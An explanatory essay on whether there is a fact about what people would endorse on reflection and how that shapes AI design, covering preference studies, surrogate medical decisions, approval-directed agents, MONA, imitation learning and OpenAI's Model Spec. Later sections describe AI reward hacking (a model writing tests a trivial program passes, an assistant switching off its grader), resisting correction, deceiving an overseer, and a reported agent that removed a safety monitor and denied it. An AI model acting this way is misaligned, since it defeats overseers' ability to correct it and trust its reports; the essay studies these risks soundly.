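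People's views also differed somewhat depending on whether they considered the same proposals in the polls or in conversations with chatbots. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, it was essentially unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, though they didn't test this.

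## Is there a settled fact about what a person would endorse?

What a person would endorse on reflection could be hard to predict because the person has a settled view, or would reach one, that the predictor hasn't found. It could also be partly undefined, so that there is no answer until someone chooses how the person will reflect. Better models and more data would help with the first problem but can't solve the second.

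Ability is mostly hidden, but once we fix the conditions, a trial shows whether the woman scrolling in bed can put her phone down. Results under different conditions don't conflict. She may be able to stop for a hundred dollars but not without payment, and both are facts about what she can do.

We can also choose a process of reflection and record the verdict a person reaches through it, but she might reach one verdict after a night's sleep and the opposite one after talking with a friend. An app can't follow both, and running more trials won't show which one counts.

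### How well people know what they want

If preferences were settled and merely hidden from others, asking people should usually reveal them. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said about their preferences with what they chose. The researchers showed 50 people who handle email at work descriptions of emails that needed a reply. The 16 descriptions covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, laborious or easy to write, from an important sender or not, and routine or novel. Each participant saw 15 pairs and picked the email in each that they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards they ranked the four features by importance.

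Participants ranked urgency highest on average (2.06, where 1 is most important), followed closely by effort (2.18). In their choices, effort had a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly they favoured an email, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Lai and colleagues also used simple rules to predict the choices. A rule that weighted the features by participants' rankings was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves.

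The two average ranks differ by only 0.12, so Lai and colleagues overstate this when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. With 16 emails, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5. Urgency may also have had opposite effects on different emails, since participants wanted help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent novel ones, although this difference was not statistically significant. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice and in 66% of their later summaries. This increase is weak evidence that they exaggerated urgency in hindsight, because each summary named nearly three times as many themes, and urgency's share of all themes rose only from about 20% to 24%.

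Even a large mismatch between these people's rankings and their choices would not show what they would endorse. Someone who keeps asking for help with laborious emails might decide, after thinking it over, that she would rather write those herself and get help when time is short. Her ranking would then be a better guide to what she endorses than her choices.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, offer a more charitable account of such mismatches. They used an existing dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants who prioritised a quality hardly favoured answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, which at first sight suggests that they didn't know their own minds.

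The text measures were part of the problem. For safety, Chen and colleagues had counted phrases that express caution, and these counts were almost unrelated to how safe participants thought an answer was. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of how safe, creative or helpful each model was, stated priorities did match the ratings. For comparable differences, the link was 0.93 rating points with other people's opinions and 0.08 with the text measures. The link disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, but some of it remained when they accounted for some models being better at everything.

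People also knew something about their preferences that the survey of their priorities among the seven qualities didn't capture. Longer answers got clearly higher ratings on average, but participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later.

So people may describe their preferences fairly well in terms of the qualities they perceive, while researchers test them on features they don't perceive or think about. The same could be true of the emails, because nobody asked how urgent each one seemed to other readers. But this self-knowledge is of little use for prediction. Adding people's stated priorities to a model that made the same predictions for everyone did not detectably improve its forecasts of which answers a person would prefer.

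### What would this patient have wanted?

When a patient can no longer make decisions, most US states tell doctors to turn to a relative or someone the patient has named, who must try to make the decision the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested how accurately these people predict patients' choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma from which they were unlikely to wake, and 2,595 relatives and other representatives guessed their answers. The guesses were right about 68% of the time. Representatives the patient had picked were no more accurate than the next of kin.

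Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives' predictions with those of a rule based on surveys of the US public, which uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. On the scenarios to which it applied, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the relatives' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

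In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs of patients and relatives who considered treatments for a stroke, the relatives predicted the patients' choices less accurately than the even simpler rule of always guessing the more common choice among the patients. The table compares the two.

| Choice | Relatives right | Always naming the more common choice |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
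| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or a trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | 58% |

The simple rule relies on hindsight, since a doctor would have to know the more common choice in advance. But it shows that relatives scored high on the first two questions because the patients tended to agree with one another. When patients disagreed, knowing the patient personally gave hardly any advantage.

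Talking about the subject beforehand may not help much either. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations make people more willing to guess without reliably making their guesses more accurate. There are exceptions, such as a study of 50 pairs, listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

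Some of the error in these figures arises because patients' own answers change. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could predict. People's wishes also vary with what they know. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* uses a survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. About 65% wanted doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, but only 9% knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for health and social differences. This is only a correlation, but it raises the question of whether relatives should predict what a patient said or what the patient would have said if they had known the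 odds.

Doctors can't check either prediction at the bedside. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that there is no way to find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so the studies use imagined situations. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes the legal standard as a question about what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if able to, combined with the moral claim that doctors should follow the answer. The question is incomplete because it doesn't specify which version of the patient would decide. A man with severe Alzheimer's disease can't weigh up his treatment, so we have to imagine a different version of him. It could be the man he was ten years ago, reading a description of his future, or the same man lucid for an hour and able to remember the past month. The two might well disagree about antibiotics for his pneumonia, particularly if he has been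 enjoying the garden.

More data about the patient would not remove this gap. Researchers have proposed predicting a patient's preferences from surveys of similar people and, more recently, with language models trained on what the patient has written. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that the change was made because a decision should reflect the patient's own values, and statistics about people of the same age or religion may not. A model trained on a patient's old messages might predict very well what he would have endorsed ten years ago, but somebody else would still have to decide whether to go by his views from that time.

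### Judgements that depend on when and how we ask

People who can still speak for themselves also give different answers at different times. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked users to rate a chatbot's answer straight away and again when they received an email that seemed related. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 of the conversations, lowering it in 32.

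This is weak evidence that trust generally falls. The 71 pairs came from only eight people, most of the conversations were about homework, and the result (*p* = 0.045) would not remain significant after correcting for the number of qualities tested. The participants' explanations are more useful. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, then learned that the policy had been repealed. In a case like this, the later judgement is better because it includes a relevant fact, and the earlier one was a mistake. Another participant said that answering the repeated surveys had made her notice how often the chatbot agreed with her, so the measurement itself changed her judgement, though arguably for the better.

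People's preferences can also shift without any new facts. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form their preferences only when asked for them. Patients view a treatment more favourably when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die, even if the two figures are equivalent. Which option people prefer can also depend on whether they choose between the options, rate them or put a price on them. After a difficult choice, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

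A patient might accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate but refuse the same operation described as having a 10% death rate. It is hard to say which preference, if either, the patient had before the doctor described the operation. But people probably construct some preferences more than others when they are asked. Kanwal and Tran note that choosing changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Someone who has refused surgery all his life will probably refuse it under either description.

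### Asking a better-informed self

A natural response is that the patient should hear both descriptions and then decide. Ideal-adviser theories in philosophy extend this idea by holding that what is good for a person depends on what she would want, or want for her present self, if she were fully informed and reasoning well. These theories are attractive because they imply that she can be wrong about her own good even if there is no standard of value outside her.

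In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. It is what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. A superintelligence would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed. Yudkowsky added that the extrapolation should itself be done as people would wish.

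Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and co-author of Claude's Constitution, has long found this kind of view attractive, but argues that it may not supply a single standard. It is easiest to apply when someone is mistaken about the facts. A man who works hard to keep his puppy happy would stop if he learned that it was a robot without feelings. His values wouldn't change, since he wanted a happy animal all along. But more information wouldn't resolve the conflict in a woman who wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't, because she already knows all the relevant facts. Saying that her ideal self would be free of the spite favours one of her desires over the other, and that needs a reason.

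Full information also changes the person who receives it. Carlsmith imagines an adviser, grown from his own mind, with a brain the size of a galaxy. The adviser wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light in patterns whose value it can't explain to him, and it says that creating happy puppies instead would be a grave mistake. Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles whether the adviser has understood something wonderful or has become alien to him.

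Smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. What she "really" values therefore depends on whether her ideal reflection includes reading it.

A person could use her present standards to choose the process for idealising herself, but she may be torn about those standards too, or may pick a process that shuts out information she needs. She could leave the choice to her idealised self, but that requires already having a way to idealise herself. It also isn't enough that she would approve of the process afterwards, because a process that made her an egoist would probably leave her glad that it had.

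### The same arguments in a different order

The order in which a person hears arguments can affect what they endorse, even when everyone agrees on which arguments they should hear. Suppose the woman is deciding whether to delete the video app. Her score starts at zero, and she endorses deleting the app if it is positive. The argument that the app makes her lose sleep adds 2, and the argument that she and her sister keep in touch by swapping clips subtracts 2. She understands and believes both, but an argument against the view she holds at the time counts only half as much.

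| Order | After the first argument | After the second | After going through both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, then sister | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Sister, then sleep | −2 | −1 | −2 |

She has the same information in both cases and no false beliefs, but she reaches opposite verdicts. Thinking for longer only entrenches both verdicts. She still scores +2 and −2 if she takes the arguments in reverse order the second time.

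The two arguments would cancel out and leave her with no verdict if an ideal process removed the halving, which a defender of ideal advisers might call a bias. Some effects of order are also hard to dismiss as biases. If she first comes to see the clips as part of her life with her sister, she may think they are worth the lost sleep. If she first comes to see the app as the cause of her exhaustion, she may reasonably think that she could phone her sister instead.

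The numbers are invented, and how often real reflection behaves like this is an open question. Carlsmith allows that different processes might converge far more than he fears.

### What can still be predicted

Many verdicts don't depend on the order in which a person considers the arguments. Suppose a third argument, that the woman has twice nearly fallen asleep at the wheel, is worth +6. The three arguments can come in six orders, and she ends up in favour of deleting the app in all of them, with scores from 2 to 7. Carlsmith accepts that many real questions are like this. None of a person's remotely plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by any of their standards. On such questions, there is a fact about what a person would endorse on reflection, even if it is hidden and differs from her quick approval.

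In the remaining cases, the person concerned could choose the process. In a discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Christiano described a view, which he tentatively attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that people have preferences about how to deliberate and that these may be easier to learn than their eventual conclusions about difficult moral questions. On this view, an AI system could learn these preferences and then carry out the deliberation. Shalowitz and colleagues similarly suggest that patients could record, while they are well, whether they would rather leave decisions to a relative or to a statistical predictor.

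This makes the verdict better defined and gives the person a say, but it doesn't guarantee that they will choose well. In the same discussion, Wei Dai worried that many people don't know how to find out what their values are, and that others think they know but are wrong. He expected AI to speed up moral philosophy later than most other work, because we understand so little of what doing it involves. Carlsmith adds that people don't treat their chosen method as infallible. Someone whose method implied that she should give up something she cherished might reasonably reject the method instead.

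A predictor can also forecast a range of outcomes. If the woman hears only the first two arguments, in random order, the right forecast is a 50% chance that she will endorse deleting the app. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal allowed for such variation, which he called "spread". She can't hear the arguments for the first time twice, so to check the forecast, researchers would have to give the arguments in random order to many people like her and count the verdicts. They could learn how much people's verdicts depend on the order, but not what she would have said if she had heard about her sister first.

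There may be only a range of views that a person would endorse, depending on how they reflect, but people will not always want to act on that range. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that someone with firm convictions has much more to lose than someone undecided by handing a question over to an unfamiliar process of reflection. An altruist who knows that half of the available processes would turn her into an egoist has learned something about those processes, and may decide to avoid them.

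### Judging from a later standpoint

Kanwal and Tran propose to decide between a person's conflicting verdicts by date. They consider everything that happens between a person and an AI system up to some final time *T*, and write *τ* for this whole history and *θ*ₜ for the person's preferences at time *t*. A way of running the system is acceptable only if

*D*(*τ*; *θ*_T) ≤ *ε*,

where *D* is how dissatisfied the person would be with the history when judging it by her preferences at the end, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction that the designers allow. If *T* is a year away, the woman's opinion next December decides whether the app treated her well tonight. This has the advantage that she will have lived with the consequences. As Kanwal and Tran acknowledge, the answer depends on *T*, and she might be content after a year and full of regret after ten.

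A more serious difficulty is that the system may have shaped the preferences used to judge it. An app whose owner profits from her attention could mention her sister before her sleep. She would then endorse keeping the app, and *D* would be low, even though nobody had told her anything untrue. A participant in another online discussion suggested that if there is no right answer about how people should reflect, an AI can't get it wrong, and people would probably be happy with wherever they ended up. But a system that can change what makes people happy could make them happy in very bad ways.

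Kanwal and Tran anticipate the difficulty and add a limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under some baseline, and cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Suppose that without the app she would give sleep a weight of 0.7 against the videos, and that the app lowers this weight by 0.05 a month. If the gap at any one time is capped at 0.1, the app would break the limit in the third month, even if she was pleased with it.

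Somebody has to choose the baseline. It could be a person's preferences without any app, but Kanwal and Tran note that comparing against no intervention works badly for addiction, where a person may need to change. In education, they add, the right comparison might be a human tutor. They acknowledge that these are moral choices.

The limit can also miss influence because it compares averages. Suppose the baseline leaves the woman undecided and the app presents the two arguments in random order, so she ends up at +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The app determines her preference every time, but her expected preference is still zero, so by this measure the app has not influenced her.

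## What does the difference mean for how AI systems are designed?

Developers have to base their systems on some prediction about people, even when those people's considered views are unsettled. Suppose the woman who scrolls in bed lets an AI assistant act on her phone. The table compares four ways the assistant could decide what to do.

| Design | What the assistant predicts | What it might do at 11 pm | If the prediction is wrong |
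|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | What she would do | Play the next clip | It does something she wouldn't have done |
| Approval-direction | How she would rate each action after thinking at length | Suggest stopping | It does something she would have objected to |
| Narrow value learning | What she wants from the task at hand | Find the clip she means to send her sister | It finds the wrong clip, and she tells it so |
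| Ambitious value learning | What she wants overall | Reorganise her evenings, her job and her phone around her sleep | It works towards a life she doesn't want |

Paul Christiano calls the first three designs act-based, because they depend on what the user wants from the assistant's next few actions. Most mistakes then affect one action, and the user can correct the assistant before the next. An assistant that is wrong about what she wants from life may repeat the error in thousands of decisions. It also has a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from pursuing its present goal.

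A system that imitates people will copy their mistakes, even if it predicts their behavior perfectly. *What is narrow value learning?* treats imitation as the simplest kind of narrow value learning, but the two differ whenever people fail at what they are trying to do. If the woman tends to send clips to the wrong contact when she is tired, a perfect imitator will do the same, while a narrow value learner will send them to her sister.

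### Helping with a task or with a life

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes the most ambitious system as one that could go on pursuing your goals if you died tomorrow or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow system learns that you want to make an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without creating another. It may correct your errors, but only those you would recognise as errors.

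An ambitious system has to predict what people would endorse after reflection, even on questions where they are uncertain or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. It must also apply the answers to technologies nobody has invented. Christiano doubts that there is a single thing a person wants in many of these cases. A narrow system can avoid most such questions and ask the user about the rest.

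People will eventually want AI systems to make much better long-term plans than they can make themselves, and a system that only carries out simple tasks seems unable to do that. Christiano replies that many of our nearer goals already serve the long term, such as staying in control of our AI systems, gaining resources, and learning more about what we want. A system could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals and let us decide what the resources are for. But it would need a reliable idea of what it means for people to be in control, and an error about that could do as much harm as an error about their ultimate values.

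Christiano also suggests that a narrow system could help people deliberate by removing mistakes they would recognise, and that we could then define what is valuable as what people would conclude from this deliberation. If people actually carried it out, nobody would need to predict the result, but somebody would still have to choose the procedure.

### Choosing what an overseer would approve

Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent in the 2010s. It has a human overseer, whom he calls Hugh. For each action *a*, the agent considers the rating *R*(*a*), from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give if he thought about the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

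chosen action = argmax_*a* E[*R*(*a*)].

The E stands for an average over the ratings the agent thinks Hugh might give, weighted by their probabilities.

The words "at length" mean that the agent has to predict whether Hugh would endorse a single action after more time and information. Without them, it would predict a quick rating, as a reward model does. An agent that predicted the woman's rating at 11 pm would play the next clip, but it might suggest stopping if it predicted her rating after a night's sleep and a look at her screen-time figures.

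Ground truth also becomes slow to collect. If Hugh spends a working day on each action, 1,000 ratings will take him about four years. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano argues that an agent would need few ratings, because it could learn what people want through inverse reinforcement learning. The ratings would mainly confirm that people approve of actions that get them what they want. If the agent predicted that people would object to the consequences of an inferred goal, it could depart from that goal.

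This relies on the competence argument's transfer premise, starting from behaviour. Many accounts of what people want fit the same behaviour, so a few ratings will separate those accounts only if Hugh happens to rate actions on which they differ.

The agent's choice also depends on how Hugh uses the scale. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives. If he instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the agent takes the detour.

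### A design the overseer can't follow

Now suppose Hugh runs a physics laboratory, and the agent could build a particle accelerator to a standard layout or to a new one that Hugh wouldn't understand even after a month's study. The standard layout is worth 60. The new one is worth 100 if the agent's reasoning is sound, and −1,000 if the agent has overlooked something Hugh cares about, such as radiation reaching the next town. Hugh can't tell which, so he would give the new layout a low rating, and the agent builds the standard one.

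By using the standard layout, Hugh has lost 40 if the new layout was sound, but otherwise he has avoided a disaster that a system confident in the wrong goal would have caused. On these invented figures, the standard layout is the better choice unless the new one is more than about 96% likely to be sound.

Christiano accepts this loss. The agent takes an action only when it looks good to both the agent and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of its decisions. But he expects its failures to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent will do mediocre work, but it won't try to thwart him. To raise the limit, Christiano proposes that Hugh judge actions with help from another approval-directed agent. He hopes that together they could keep up with the system they oversee.

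*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, made without seeing the results. A scheme therefore gets no extra credit for a benefit the overseer doesn't foresee. Developers could put great effort into these estimates, even running whole research projects to make them, which would be a practical way of considering an action at length.

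In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so a trivial program would pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote much better programs.

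MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its high rating in a single step. It also gives up good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which top players at first took for a blunder. In Go, the score records exactly who won, so a baffling strategy that scores well must be good, but in most other tasks such a strategy may be exploiting an error in the score.

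### How much understanding is enough to avoid disaster?

Christiano thinks an act-based agent can be safe without knowing people well. With only the vaguest understanding, it could guess that killing the user is something the user wouldn't do, wouldn't approve of and doesn't want. He thinks a huge range of imperfect accounts of someone's preferences are good enough to start from, because an agent with any of them will ask the user what to do, avoid manipulating them, and get closer to the right account as it learns.

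The evidence on moral judgement supports him for clear-cut cases, which language models already handled well in 2023. Ruling out gross harms mostly requires judging those cases correctly. Choosing the best plan requires ranking the leading candidates correctly, and people often disagree about the ranking.

Yudkowsky objected that a system might predict people by assuming that they choose and approve of whatever maximises some measure of value. If it got the measure slightly wrong, it might kill its users because that scored highest. Christiano answered that any human would find this a comically bad prediction, so the question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice. Ryan Carey, in the same discussion, thought Christiano seemed right about the kinds of actions people take. But an agent that searches for the highest-rated action will also consider actions very different from those.

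If a predictor misses one harmful plan in a thousand and its errors are independent, screening 100 harmful plans leaves about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. With 10,000, this is almost certain. As with reward models, errors are also likely to be more common among unfamiliar plans, and overoptimisation favours plans that the predictor rates too highly. So Christiano's claim is plausible for an agent that chooses among familiar actions, but much less so for one that searches widely.

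Carey mentioned quantilisation as one way to limit the search. The agent picks at random from the better actions that people take. If it picks from the best tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it is among people. A harm that people cause one time in a million then happens at most one time in 100,000.

Asking the overseer to think at length can also create a new way for bad plans to get approved. One reader imagined an agent that simulates the overseer, Hugh, describes every possible action to him in detail and takes the one he rates highest. That action might be one whose description brainwashes the simulated Hugh. The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process suggests the actions, though a wide enough search could still find actions he misjudges.

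In 2026, a researcher who rejects Christiano's methods for building approval-directed agents tried to rescue the idea. He contrasted an agent that wants a person, Hugh, to give it a high rating in the future with one that judges each plan by what Hugh, as he is now, would think of it. The first may decide to deceive Hugh, but the second will reject that plan because Hugh objects to being deceived. People sometimes work this way too. A man who prides himself on his honesty and admires an honest friend wouldn't want to win that friend's respect with a trick, even if it was sure to succeed.

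The researcher doesn't claim to know how to build such a machine. A person considers millions of plans a year, far too many for the overseer, Hugh, to check, so the agent would need a learned model of him, which could be wrong. Hugh also can't yet judge ideas he has never heard of. A commenter pointed out that if the imagined approval drifted away from what is good, no feedback would correct it. The design removes a reason to deceive Hugh, but its success depends on how well the agent predicts his views.

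### Doing only what people do

Developers could avoid strange plans altogether by training a system to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, and an advanced imitator should not imitate people that poorly.

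Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitators would be dangerous anyway, which they take from Yudkowsky, Christiano and others.

| How an imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Part of the program decides what to think about in order to predict well, and takes over the world to predict better | That part has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so it won't learn that it can affect the outside world |
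| The program suspects that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copies a "mistake" they have planted to gain power here | An explanation without the beings fits the same data and is simpler |
| "Do this optimally" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so the program learns the simpler rule | No person has ever acted optimally in this sense, and an advanced learner could see the difference |
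| The program continues what it takes to be a story about an AI that conquers the world | Human authors can describe a conquest, but they can't write a plan that would work |
| To predict people who plan, the program must be able to plan, and it uses this ability to take over | It only needs to plan as people do, and nothing in it would carry out the plan |
| Part of the program has its own goal, and imitates people during training so that training leaves the goal alone | In training, that part would only pass on an imitation made elsewhere in the program, so something simpler would tend to replace it |

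Cohen and Hutter admit that their last reply isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how developers build the program.

Matthew Barnett accepted the paper's conclusion but thought its main argument was weak. When Grilo (2024) posted part of the paper on a forum, Barnett replied that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do with such power. Grilo thought that most people who received $10 million would have little desire to take risks to reach $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this restraint. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted the $10 trillion without others' consent, if they could get it. Another participant noted that some people want humanity to die out, so it also matters whom the system imitates.

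Barnett's objection applies to any prediction based on past behaviour, because that behaviour reflects what people could do as well as what they wanted. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion can still hold if the imitator's abilities stay close to human ones, but then, as Barnett says, the imitator is safe mainly because its abilities are limited.

Those limits are also a drawback of the design. A system that imitates engineers will design bridges about as well as they do, and asking it for something better may not help. The online post *Alignment* proposes giving a language model the goal of doing what a particular person would have wanted after careful thought. One critic replied that a model trained only to predict internet text will continue that instruction the way internet text usually does. If someone asks it for the blueprints of a fusion power plant, it will produce fictional or faulty ones,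 because those are the only ones on the internet.

### Rewards on top of imitation

Developers usually want more than imitation, so they reward a text predictor for good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. The penalty is supposed to keep the chatbot from doing things that people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail because a predictor is uncertain in new situations.

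Suppose an unprecedented event lets an AI assistant get full marks by switching off the program that grades it. The people it was trained to imitate would never do this, but a cautious predictor of their behavior has no data on the situation, so it gives switching off the grader a probability of 1 in 1,000. The usual penalty for departing from the predictor is the KL divergence. To calculate it, we divide the assistant's probability for each action it takes by the predictor's, then average the logarithms of these ratios. An assistant that always switches off the grader gets a penalty of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The penalty would be infinite if it were calculated from the people's actual probability of doing this, which is zero.

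More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues proved that after an unprecedented event, a system can get nearly the maximum reward while incurring a penalty that depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. The amount of data doesn't appear directly in their bound on the penalty. As data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but their number falls extremely slowly. They point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

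The proof concerns an idealised predictor, and Cohen and colleagues thought the systems of the time were too weak to fail in precisely this way. But when they trained a language model with rewards, it did exploit its predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with bad though not catastrophic results. They suggest a predictor that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, so that the system avoids anything the person *might* not do. This solves the problem in theory, but the method takes too much computation to run, and nobody has yet tested an approximation.

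### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 combines several of these predictions. OpenAI says it wants its models to serve what people value, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what that is. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use past conversations, memories and other context to infer what people intend and prefer.

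OpenAI doesn't want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or one that privately decides what someone really wants, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

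So GPT uses a forecast of what the user would endorse on reflection to choose what to mention, and leaves the decision to the user. This limits the harm from mistaken forecasts. If GPT wrongly predicts that the user will regret the email, the user loses a few seconds to an unnecessary question, whereas if GPT had held the email back, a justified complaint might have gone unsent. OpenAI also requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown, so that people can step in if it misjudges what they want.

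Consulting the user works less well when an agent runs for hours between instructions. It can't ask about each of 5,000 steps, so it has to act on its predictions for most of them. How it describes a choice can also affect the user's answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Predicting people better would not have prevented this if the agent already knew that OpenAI would object.
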